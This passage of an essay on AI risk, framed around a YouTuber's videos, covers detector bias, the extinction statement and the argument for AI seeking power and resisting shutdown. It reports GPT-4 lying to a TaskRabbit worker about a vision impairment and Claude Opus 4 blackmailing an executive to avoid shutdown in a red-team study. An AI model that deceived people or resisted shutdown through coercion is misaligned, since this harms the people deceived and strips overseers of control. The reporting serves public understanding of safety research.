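There were many immediate threats that month. On 22 May a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The viewers who commented worried mostly about work and about companies keeping the best systems for themselves. One student had run their own essay through GPTZero, a program meant to detect AI writing, which labelled it machine-written. Weixin Liang and colleagues found the same fault on a larger scale in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against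 Non-native English Writers* (2023). On average, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of English-test essays by foreign students, but they made very few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. False accusations of cheating were already happening, though they are a small harm compared with war.

None of the comments mentions extinction, which was about to become front-page news. On 30 May, the day after Scott's video, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. Scott could not have known about the statement, but plenty of earlier material was available. In an open letter in March, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, had called for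 a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4 and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The argument behind that fear starts from a machine that pursues a goal and plans better than people do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the machine off, so the machine has reason to seek all three. Its developers can reward only the behaviour they see, so they cannot be sure which goal their training has produced. If that goal conflicts with human survival, people will have to stop a machine that can out-plan them.

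Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought this far-fetched. He argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers would make AI safe gradually, as they had with jet engines. His first point doesn't answer the argument, which doesn't depend on an urge to dominate, only on a goal and a competent plan. His second point is stronger. It holds as long as the early failures are small enough to learn from, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will be.

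Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let outside testers see whether the model could act on its own. With some help from the testers, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers still concluded that GPT-4 could not survive and spread by itself.

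Aengus Lynch and colleagues went further in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study with Anthropic in which they put 16 leading models in charge of email at invented companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure does not predict how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. The result is still evidence against the idea that a machine would resist its owners only if somebody programmed it to.

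Dividing threats into immediate and distant ones can therefore be misleading, because the same ability can contribute to both. An AI agent that can carry out a long series of steps without supervision is useful to a fraudster today, and the same ability would make a machine with the wrong goal hard to stop. Cheap copies like Alpaca matter for both kinds of threat because they give such abilities to people who may take no precautions.

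### AGI and the year 2100

Scott returned to the subject, though only for a few minutes, in "Let's Time Travel To The Year 2100" on 8 January 2024. Three days earlier, Katja Grace and colleagues had published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the date was 2060. The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%.

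When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date given even odds moved to 2116. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two answers should have been close together, but they fall on either side of Scott's chosen year, 2100. If the earlier date is nearer the truth, AGI will have existed for half a century by 2100 and will have affected most of the other things a forecaster might want to predict for that year, from medicine to space travel, so it would be a mistake to treat it as one development among many.
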